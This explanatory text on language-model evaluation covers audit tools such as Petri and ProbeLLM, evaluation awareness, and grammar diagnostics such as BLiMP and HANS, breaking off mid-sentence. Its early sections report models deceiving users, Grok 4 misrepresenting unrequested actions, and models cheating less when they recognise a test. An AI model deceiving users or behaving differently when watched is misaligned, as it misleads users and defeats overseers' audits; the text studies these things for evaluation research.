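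Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on each target with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from three companies scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, since both rarely deceived users or helped them do harm. Grok 4 deceived users more often, and it repeatedly did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the Grok result still illustrates what an audit by conversation can find, because a test of single questions gives a model no chance to lie about its earlier actions.

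### Why the failure rate is not the rate in ordinary use

If ProbeLLM finds a wrong answer and the reference answer is correct, the target failed on that question, regardless of how the search found it. The percentage of failures is harder to interpret because the search is designed to test the target more often on the kinds of questions it gets wrong.

Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones, and only 2 percent of users' questions are hard. If a search finds the hard kind, 80 of its 100 questions might be hard.

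| | Failure rate | Share of users' questions | Share of the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy questions | 1% | 98% | 20% |
| Hard questions | 50% | 2% | 80% |
| Overall failure rate | | 2% | 40% |

The search produces a failure rate of 40 percent, about twenty times the rate that users experience. Researchers cannot correct this by simply dividing by twenty, because the ratio depends on how many of users' questions are hard. If 20 percent were hard, users would see a failure rate of about 11 percent, and the search would still produce 40 percent. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, researchers have to test a random sample of real questions, or find out how common each kind of question is and weight the results accordingly.

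Petri's scores have a similar limitation, even though every target gets the same seeds. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Adding twenty seeds about sycophancy would raise the average sycophancy score of most models, even if the models stayed the same.

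ProbeLLM's error rates are less suitable even for comparing models, since the search adapts to each target and two models therefore answer different questions. Large differences are still informative, such as the one between GPT-3.5, which got 75 percent of its questions wrong on average, and GPT-5.2, which got 29 percent wrong. Small differences may depend on which model wrote the questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 had nearly equal average error rates of 31 and 32 percent. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote them, the rates were 56 and 46 percent. Huang and colleagues take these results as evidence that ProbeLLM works with different question writers. It does find plenty of failures with either one, but the error rate clearly depends on both the question writer and the target.

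A target can also be marked wrong because the question writer made a mistake in the reference answer. If 6.4 percent of reference answers are wrong, as the human check suggests, answering those questions correctly would add 6.4 percentage points to a target's error rate. That would be less than a tenth of the failures recorded for Llama-3.1-8B, which got about 80 percent wrong, but more than a fifth of those recorded for GPT-5.2. The better the target, the larger the share of its recorded failures that may come from wrong reference answers. Judges make mistakes too, especially where there is no reference answer, as in Petri.

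ProbeLLM also records a failure after a single wrong answer, so some of the failures it records may be due to chance.

A search that finds few failures is only weak evidence that a model has few. ProbeLLM can't explore questions whose answers its question writer can't verify, and Petri's auditor starts from scenarios that somebody thought to write, although it may find unexpected behaviour within them.

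### When the target recognises the test

An audit is informative only if the target model behaves as it would with a real user. Many models can tell tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, so good behaviour in an audit may be a response to the test itself. This matters more for audits of behaviour than for tests of knowledge, because a model that recognises a test can easily be more honest but can't name a country's capital if it doesn't know it.

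The simplest way to measure recognition is to ask the model whether it is being tested. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) object that the question is itself a cue, much as a warning about nonsense makes nonsense easier to spot. Another way is to count how often a model mentions a test without being asked, but this misses recognition the model does not put into words.

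The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Counting only the mentions would have made the newer model look worse at recognising tests.

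Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish test prompts from real use. These are simple classifiers, and their input was the numbers Llama-3.3-70B computes internally rather than its words. The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. The best probe scored 0.829, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only the length of the prompt.

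They then applied one of the better probes, with a score of 0.816, to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. It classed 37 percent of the prompts in one set as test-like, 81 and 94 percent in two others, and 100 percent in the fourth. The model therefore contained the information needed to recognise most of these tests, though a probe can't show that the model used it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar distinction inside all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer of each.

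In late 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave the model opportunities for blackmail and other crimes. The model had often said that it recognised the tests, so the company did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes this explanation from the system card, the document Anthropic published about the model's testing.

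The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (released in November 2026) reports how often recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The post criticises the card for giving little indication of how the choices changed. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is, or by how much.

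OpenAI has the same problem. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra lists recognition as a limitation of the company's alignment results. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1 percent of samples when the model reasoned at length. This figure and Anthropic's 43 percent come from different methods, so their closeness means little.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. In this small experiment, the models worked on a task with an opportunity to cheat. The prompts formed a minimal pair, identical except that one began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The extra line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.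 The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. The 34 percent may also underestimate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in real use, since the model could have recognised the test in some runs without being told.

### What gives a test away

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of cue that a scenario is artificial. Some come from careless design, such as a user who behaves implausibly, tools that return contradictory results, or an obviously planted temptation. Others are inherent in what the scenario tests. To find out whether a model will abuse its authority, for example, an auditor has to give it unusual authority, which is already suspicious.

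Researchers can reduce the first kind. Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and its developers also made the seeds more realistic. On Claude models, the two changes together cut recognition by a median of 47.3 percent relative to the earlier version. This figure counts only recognition that the models put into words, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about unstated recognition. The changes also made the temptations come later and less obviously. Some targets missed them, so a lower rate of bad behaviour did not always mean better behaviour. A newer add-on called Dish tests the model inside the software that its real users have, with the real system prompt and tools. According to Meridian Labs, this leaves fewer invented details for the target to notice.

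Benchmark questions have the opposite problem, because a model may recognise them if it has seen them or similar questions before. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. Even newly written questions may have a familiar style. Nguyen and colleagues found that their probe misclassified some real users' mathematics questions as tests because they resembled benchmark problems.

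## Controlled diagnostic datasets

A diagnostic dataset differs from a search for failures in that every model gets the same items and the designers decide in advance what a wrong answer will mean. They choose a construct and a contrast that depends on it, and hold everything else constant. They then produce enough items to limit the effect of chance, have people check them, and work out what a model would score by guessing. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) did this for English grammar and has become a standard test.

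### How BLiMP tests grammar

BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs) covers 12 areas of grammar, divided into 67 narrower contrasts called paradigms, each with 1,000 minimal pairs. The table gives one pair from each of four areas and the percentage of pairs in that area that GPT-2 and individual people got right.

| Area | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
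| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Words like "ever" | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Limits on moving question words | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |

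Ordinary text contains few ungrammatical sentences of any particular kind, so the researchers generated all the pairs. Linguists wrote a template for each paradigm, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. Labels for each entry's grammar and meaning keep the program from, for example, giving an object to a verb that can't take one. The sentences in a pair have the same number of entries and differ in at most one of them, so neither has much advantage in length or vocabulary.

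Twenty people then did the same task as the models on five pairs from each paradigm, choosing the more acceptable sentence in each pair. The majority agreed with the dataset's label on 96.4 percent of these pairs, and individuals agreed 88.6 percent of the time. Two other paradigms failed this check, and the researchers dropped them. People saw only 335 of the 67,000 pairs, but a mistake in a template usually affects many of its sentences, so a small sample has a good chance of revealing it.

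A model passes a pair if

log P(good sentence) > log P(bad sentence)

Guessing would therefore score 50 percent on average. In 19 out of 20 tries, a model that guessed on a paradigm of 1,000 pairs would score between about 47 and 53 percent. GPT-2 scored 81.5 percent overall, while a much simpler model that predicts each word from the four before it scored 61.2 percent. The breakdown is more useful than the total. It shows, for instance, that GPT-2 did 22 points worse on subject-verb agreement when an attractor stood between the subject and the verb.

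One drawback of comparing whole sentences is that words after the critical one also affect the probabilities. A model might give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" only because "numerous" rarely follows "is". Warstadt and colleagues therefore also compared probabilities at the critical word alone, where the pairs allowed it. The results were similar overall but differed for some paradigms.

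*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, uses another rule for BLiMP, comparing the two sentences' average log probability per token. Averaging can reverse a result when the sentences have different numbers of tokens. Suppose the good sentence has eight tokens and a log probability of −40, and the bad one has seven tokens and a log probability of −38.5. The bad sentence has the higher total, but the good one has the higher average, at −5.0 against −5.5.

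### Why pairs work better than single sentences

The linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues have argued that if the probability a model gives a sentence reveals whether it is grammatical, every grammatical sentence should fall above some threshold and every ungrammatical one below it. They also point out that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. Hu and colleagues give a formal argument for why no such threshold should be expected and why comparing sentences in pairs can still test a model's knowledge of grammar.

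They start from how text comes about. A writer has a message m to express and puts it into words either grammatically or with an error. The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways it could have arisen, where g stands for whether the wording is grammatical:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Two assumptions simplify this sum. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording, and errors are rare. (If two wordings have the same meaning, they count as two messages.) Nearly all the probability of a grammatical sentence then comes from its own message:

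log P(good) ≈ log P(m)

An ungrammatical sentence typically arises when a writer intends a message and makes a mistake. If e is roughly the probability of that particular mistake,

log P(bad) ≈ log P(m) + log e

In a well-matched minimal pair, m is the same in both lines. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

log P(good) − log P(bad) ≈ −log e

Since e is far below 1, the difference is positive however likely the message is. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with unmatched sentences by comparing a sentence about Cordelia with one about "he", a far more common subject. The table adds invented probabilities to their example.

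| Sentence | P(message) | P(error) | P(sentence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He went to the store himself | 10⁻⁴ | no error | 10⁻⁴ |
| He went to the store herself | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Cordelia went to the store herself | 10⁻⁸ | no error | 10⁻⁸ |
| Cordelia went to the store himself | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ |

For each subject, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. But "He went to the store herself" is ten times as probable as the grammatical sentence about Cordelia, so no probability threshold can classify all four sentences correctly.

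Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this argument and tested them with four base models on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. One was that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, because the sentences share a message. The probabilities were correlated, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. This is fairly weak support for the argument, since two sentences that share almost all their words would probably have similar probabilities under any theory.

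A more demanding prediction is that the gap in log probability within a pair should track the gap in people's acceptability ratings, even though people rated each sentence separately. This held in both English and Chinese. The link should also weaken when a pair is poorly matched, but this was clear only in English.

The last prediction is that probability separates unpaired sentences poorly. The AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency, while the models got about 80 percent of minimal pairs right. The two figures are roughly comparable because an AUROC is also a success rate on pairs, here formed at random. Pairing therefore helped, though it gave only a modest improvement over the best corrected score.

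The argument answers the objection about thresholds, because even a model with perfect grammar would fail that test. But it doesn't show that a model can judge a single sentence as people do.

### Items on which a shortcut fails

Other diagnostic datasets test a suspicion about how models reach their answers. Many use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). An early example, FraCaS (1996), covers many linguistic phenomena but is too small to support general conclusions, according to *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025).

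*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of language understanding, includes a diagnostic set of about 1,100 examples. Wang and colleagues took sentences from sources such as news and Reddit, made small edits, and labelled each example with the phenomena it tests. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse doesn't hold. The words are the same in both directions, so counting shared words can't give the answer. Wang and colleagues recommended using the set to compare models with each other, but not to compare one category with another, since a low score in logic might only mean that the logic items are harder.

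*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a dataset that tests whether models rely on specific shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. In MNLI, a large training set for this kind of inference, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, so training on MNLI did little to discourage it.

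Consider the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so a model using the shortcut will answer that it is implied. A reader who understands the passive knows that the actor did the paying, and will answer that it isn't. HANS also includes items on which the shortcut works:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Shortcut's answer | Correct answer |
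| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Implied | Implied |
| The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | Implied | Not implied |

HANS has 30,000 items, and the shortcut gives the right answer on half of them. A model that always used the shortcut would therefore score 50 percent overall, the same as a model that guessed. Researchers have to score the halves separately to tell the two apart, because a model using the shortcut would score 100 percent on one half and 0 percent on the other, while a guessing model would score 50 percent on each.

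McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI on the HANS dataset. All four were almost always right when the hypothesis was implied, but usually scored below 10 percent when it wasn't. The best, Google's BERT, scored 84 percent on MNLI's own test but 0 percent on HANS items that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A score that far below chance is more informative than one near 50 percent because it suggests the model is consistently applying a wrong rule. People recruited online also made many mistakes, but they scored 75 percent on one kind of item and 77 percent on the other, so the shortcut probably didn't cause their mistakes.

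*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general method called CheckList, which borrows from software testing. Testers list the abilities a system needs and write several types of test for each. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes three types. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one behaviour. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing a customer's name in a restaurant review. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a particular way, such as adding a complaint to the review. Invariance tests are especially easy to write because they need no answer key. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

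Contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, apply the idea of minimal pairs to existing test sets. Experts make small changes to a test item, usually to change the right answer. Researchers can then count how often a model gets every version right, which a model is unlikely to do if it relies on a shortcut that ignores the change.

### Cues that give away the answer

Sometimes the dataset itself contains cues that give away the right answer. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from surface features of the question, mainly which words and two-word sequences it contained. Such a classifier can't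 reason about law or space, so any success must come from cues.

They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 0 means performance no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect performance. With two equally likely answers, a kappa of 0.2 means 60 percent accuracy and 0.6 means 80 percent. The best classifier's kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, and kappas were consistently above 0.6 on two of them, one about corporate lobbying and the other about spatial reasoning.

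Whether language models use these cues is less clear. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 44 models on questions that the classifier got right and questions that it got wrong. Models from several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, did somewhat better on the questions it got right. The researchers call this inconclusive, since those questions may also be easier. The classifiers had an advantage over the language models because they learned the cues from labelled questions in the same benchmark. A language model that has never seen the benchmark could use a cue only if it had learned the same association elsewhere.

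The standard remedy is to test the dataset on a system that cannot have the ability being tested, and to revise the items if it succeeds. Wang and colleagues tested two classifiers that saw only the hypothesis, which scored 32.7 and 36.4 percent on the GLUE diagnostic set, close to chance for three labels. Warstadt and colleagues used a simple model that looks at only five words at a time for a similar purpose on BLiMP, and concluded from its low score that local word patterns were probably not enough to solve the dataset.

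Such a check rules out only the shortcuts that the simple system can use. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) assigned each BLiMP paradigm a simple handwritten rule, based on features such as word position. The rules averaged 84.35 percent, more than GPT-2, and solved 14 paradigms perfectly. For subject-verb agreement, matching the verb to the first noun is enough, because the templates always put the subject first.

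The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the rules, and they chose a rule to suit each paradigm. A language model doesn't get this help, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that models work this way. But the result means that a high score on these paradigms doesn't show whether a model knows sentence structure or follows a rule about word order.

They recommend using example sentences from linguistics publications instead, which have more varied structures. Their preferred collection, LI-Adger, has 519 sentence types with eight handwritten sentences each. Once its scores were corrected for sentence length and word frequency, a model that looks at only three words at a time did about as well on LI-Adger's sentence pairs as small neural networks trained on text such as speech to children.

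Hu and colleagues warn that loosely matched pairs can make models look worse than they are. In a related collection of examples from the same linguistics journal, one pair sets a sentence about apples falling against one about a submarine emerging. Because the sentences convey different messages, the effect of meaning no longer cancels out when they are compared. Templates give researchers tight control over a small range of structures, while published examples are more varied but may be less well matched.

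### Faulty items

Templates can produce odd sentences, such as BLiMP's "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues consider this harmless because both sentences in the pair are equally implausible. The argument about messages supports their view. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues are less sure, citing evidence that implausibility affects people's judgments even when people choose between two sentences, which could make the human scores less reliable.

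It is worse if the supposedly bad sentence in a pair is acceptable. This risk grows when researchers generate pairs automatically in many languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) took real sentences from grammatically annotated collections and changed a verb form to break agreement, producing 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. In Turkish, however, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and plural subjects that came first did so 84 percent of the time in the collected sentences. Treating the singular verb as an error would penalise a model for predicting normal Turkish.

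Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted how often subjects and verbs agreed in each language, and excluded a contrast if the rate was significantly below 90 percent. They kept contrasts when the counts were inconclusive. In 14 of the 101 languages, the counts did not clearly confirm any contrast, so scores for those languages are less trustworthy.

### Items seen in training

A model may also have seen the test items in its training text, a problem known as contamination. Dataset designers can keep the answers private, as in some GLUE tasks, or generate new items, which is easy with templates. An experiment with HANS suggests that new items alone aren't enough.

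McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 examples of the same kinds as those in HANS, but none of the HANS items themselves. Most of the models then did very well on HANS. Training on similar examples can therefore raise a model's score even when the test items are left out.

To find out whether the models had learned something more general, the researchers withheld whole kinds of item from the extra training, which is a stricter test than withholding individual items. BERT did well on some of the withheld kinds, but it scored 0 percent on passives where the premise implied the hypothesis, probably because the extra training had included only passives where the premise did not imply it. BERT did improve on a separate dataset of comparisons with different vocabulary, so it had learned more than the templates.

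Another risk of using real sentences is that a model may have memorised them. In MultiBLiMP, the good sentence comes from an existing text and the bad one is an altered copy, so a model that has memorised the original will give it a higher probability whether or not it has learned the grammar. BLiMP is less exposed to this problem because a program generated both sentences in each pair.

### Scores near the ceiling

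A dataset stops being useful for comparing models once most of them get nearly everything right. On MultiBLiMP's English items, which test only agreement, the largest models of each family scored between 96.0 and 99.5 percent. At that level, errors in the dataset can matter as much as errors by the models. For 3.6 percent of the BLiMP pairs that people checked, a majority disagreed with the template's label, so a model could get a perfect score only by choosing the answer most people rejected on those pairs.

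Adding languages made the test harder again. Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models, and the best two, Llama3-70B and Gemma3-27B, averaged 90.2 percent across all languages. On the languages with the least text online, they scored 81.1 and 78.3 percent. Much smaller models, each trained on a single language, did best in 14 languages. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

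Some of the remaining errors may have little to do with grammar. Models were more likely to choose the wrong verb form when the correct one had more tokens, a confound that affects some languages more than others. Post-trained models also scored about 3.3 percentage points lower than base models, after controlling for size and model family. Post-training may have removed some grammatical knowledge, but it also changes which texts a model assigns high probability, so the probabilities of isolated sentences may be a poorer measure of that knowledge.

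### Tests that disagree

Two datasets meant to measure the same trait can give different results. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, examined two tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both measure how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, so 50 percent is neutral. The researchers trained BERT five times in each of two sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training data. The table gives the average and standard deviation across the five runs.

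| | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All categories, smaller BERT | 57.1 ± 2.8 | 57.4 ± 0.7 |
| All categories, larger BERT | 60.3 ± 1.7 | 59.0 ± 0.7 |
| Religion, smaller BERT | 68.9 ± 8.0 | 51.8 ± 2.8 |
| Religion, larger BERT | 72.2 ± 2.1 | 54.4 ± 3.3 |

The overall scores from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs agree well, but on religion one test showed a strong leaning towards stereotypes and the other almost none. The tests use different sentences, and one has only 105 items on religion and the other 156. For items within a single sentence, they also calculate different probabilities. StereoSet measures how probable the word for the group is given the rest of the sentence, and CrowS-Pairs measures how probable the rest is given that word. The two religion scores are therefore different measurements, and neither can be assumed to represent religious stereotyping itself.

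The random seed also affected the diagnostic results. On many items, three of the five models gave one result and the other two gave the opposite. Yet the same models had nearly identical scores on an ordinary sentiment task, so a developer could retrain a model, see no change in its usual scores and not notice that its diagnostic results had shifted. Aribandi and colleagues recommend limiting conclusions to the specific trained model tested, and trying new diagnostics on several versions of a model. The second recommendation is hard to follow for the largest models, which are too expensive to train repeatedly.

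Disagreement within a single dataset can be just as informative. Four BLiMP paradigms test whether models know when to use "that" and when to use a question word such as "what". "Brett knew what many waiters find" is correct, but "Brett knew that many waiters find" is not, because "find" lacks an object. If the sentence ends with "find coins", "that" is correct and "what" is wrong. Warstadt and colleagues found that models mostly succeeded when "that" was correct and failed when it wasn't. A model that always gave "that" a higher probability would produce this pattern, but its average score across the paradigms could look like partial knowledge of the rule. They therefore advise looking at several paradigms before deciding whether a model has learned a grammatical concept.

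## The same test items, asked in words and scored by probability

Warstadt and colleagues scored BLiMP by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. A researcher can also show the model the same two sentences and ask which is better. Because the items are the same, they can't explain any difference between the two scores. Several groups have compared the two methods since 2023, mostly on grammar. Which method gives the higher score depends on the model.

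### Four tasks, each measured four ways

Hu and Levy used four tasks to test three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models (text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003).

| Task | Items | Direct measurement | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the true last word | What word is most likely to come next? |
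| Choose the more plausible word | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "the interview" | Whether "arrow" is more probable | Which word is more likely, arrow or interview? |
| Judge one sentence | 735 minimal pairs from BLiMP and a similar dataset, SyntaxGym | Whether the good sentence is more probable than its twin | Is this a good sentence of English, Yes or No? |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | The same comparison | Which sentence is better, 1 or 2? |

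Each question came in three versions. The simplest version of the word-prediction question ended with the unfinished sentence, so the model could answer by continuing it. Another was an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant". The most complex gave the sentence first and then the question, which put more text between the sentence and the answer.

Direct measurement did best in nearly every comparison. The few exceptions were in the two word-level tasks. The smallest Flan-T5, for instance, predicted last words best when given the instruction. Results from the questions also correlated less with the direct results as the task or the question moved further from plain next-word prediction.

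One of the four comparisons, the single-sentence task, puts questioning at a disadvantage. Direct measurement only requires the model to rank the good sentence above the bad one, but the question requires a separate verdict on each. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 after the good sentence and 0.7 after the bad one. It distinguishes the two, but "Yes" is the more likely answer both times, so only half its verdicts are right. The sentence-comparison task avoids this problem. Models that did better than chance on single sentences improved when they could compare the pair, but direct measurement still generally gave higher scores.

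Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on a metalinguistic question is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested. To answer correctly, the model has to distinguish the two sentences and report the result. If its probabilities rank a pair correctly but its answer is wrong, the model contained the relevant information but failed to report it. Without the probabilities, a wrong answer can't be traced to either step.

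A smaller test in Chinese shows that direct measurement can miss knowledge too. On comparisons of Chinese sentences, text-davinci-003 scored about 80 percent when asked in words and 60 percent when its probabilities were measured directly. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may need some Chinese text before it can score a Chinese sentence properly. But text-davinci-003 was also one of the study's post-trained models, and later work found that post-trained models scored higher when asked than by direct measurement on English sentences as well.

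### A dispute over 80 sentences

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested text-davinci-002 (davinci2), text-davinci-003 (davinci3) and ChatGPT only by asking them questions. They took 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight grammatical phenomena, and asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times about each sentence.

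Only 57.2 percent of the 2,400 answers were correct, and 74.7 percent were "yes". Davinci3 answered "yes" 89.1 percent of the time. No model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The overall figures imply that the models accepted about 82 percent of the grammatical sentences and 68 percent of the ungrammatical ones, so they distinguished the two only slightly. Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences and did far better on the ungrammatical ones.

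The models' answers were also unstable. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the model's more common answer. People were more consistent, and became even more consistent as sentences were repeated. Dentella and colleagues took this instability as a sign that the models were not applying any rule. But the models ran on default settings, which normally include random sampling. A model that always gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 would produce about two deviating answers in ten. The instability therefore shows that the models were uncertain, but their judgments could still have had a consistent basis.

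Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature under test, and compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 assigned to the two. Both models scored at or near the maximum on every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. One ungrammatical example begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and never gives "the athlete" a verb. People got only 47.1 percent of the centre-embedding sentences right.

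The researchers also questioned some of the labels. Dentella and colleagues had labeled "Gary still perhaps drives to work" and similar sentences as ungrammatical, but 43 percent of participants accepted them.

The instructions had also differed, with people pressing one key for "correct" and another for "incorrect" while the models answered freely. Hu and colleagues therefore gave four models the instruction that people had seen, to respond with C or N. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people, but davinci2 and davinci3 were still near chance.

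Davinci3 is the most informative case. It no longer favoured "yes", but its answers were still hardly better than guesses, so that bias does not explain its poor accuracy. Its probabilities, however, ranked most of the pairs correctly, which shows that the model had information its answers did not reflect.

### Did people and models face the same standard?

In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that people had judged single sentences, while the models now only had to rank pairs. More than half of the sentences in the new test were also not in the original one. The team looked for a probability threshold that would separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best threshold classified only 60 percent of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58 percent for davinci3, close to the 59 and 56 percent the models had scored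 when asked in words.

The threshold test is a poor measure of grammatical knowledge because, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues argued, even a model with perfect grammar would fail it. The test also used total probabilities without correcting for length. The sentence about the trophy is ungrammatical because a word is missing, but being shorter tends to raise its probability. The two pairs of percentages therefore come from different measurements, and their closeness doesn't show that they have the same cause.

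The objection about people is stronger, because ranking pairs does not show that a model can judge a single sentence, which people do easily. To compare people and models on pairs, researchers need people's choices between the sentences in those same pairs. BLiMP includes these choices, but this test did not.

Hu and colleagues found that the difference in surprisal (negative log probability) between a sentence and its twin correlated with how often people accepted the sentence, at −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. This is weaker evidence of human-like judgment than it looks, because the grammatical sentences are mostly less surprising to the models than their twins, and people mostly accept them. That difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would produce a strong correlation even if the models captured none of the finer differences within each group.

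Leivada and colleagues also found a scoring error in the C-or-N test. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues had counted the final letter as a correct answer. Such replies should count as errors, but one example is little evidence about the overall scores. A greater concern about GPT-4's good result is that the model may have seen the original sentences in training, since they were already online.

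Dentella and colleagues anticipated the defence that the models didn't understand the question, and replied that it makes claims of human-like ability unfalsifiable, since any test a model fails can be called unsuitable. Their objection would be fair if nobody had run another test, but direct measurement could also have given results near chance, and it didn't. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring obstacles such as a misunderstood question.

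The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that the minimal-pair results strongly qualify the original negative findings. Both results can be true of davinci3, which judged sentences badly when asked, though its probabilities still reflected much of the relevant grammar. The answers alone do not support the broader claim by Dentella and colleagues that the models had not learned the rules.

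### Weaker models lose more from a demanding test

Children often fail a test because of its extra demands. For example, infants of six to nine months can look towards an object that someone names, long before they can name it themselves. Hu and Frank asked whether demanding tests likewise reduce the performance of the weakest language models most. They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

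In two reasoning tasks, they compared production, where the model writes an answer, with forced choice, where the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to set answers. One task was to complete patterns of digits, and the other was to solve problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one such problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 in total, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3, the tempting one 0.2, and all other answers a combined 0.5, it passes the forced choice between the two but will write a wrong answer 70 percent of the time.

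They used two language tasks to compare asking a model a question with measuring its probabilities directly. In the first, the model predicted the last word of a passage. In the second, it chose the grammatical sentence from each pair in BLiMP and in the set that Hu and colleagues had built from the 80 disputed sentences.

For tasks scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the effect of the demands as a difference in log odds:

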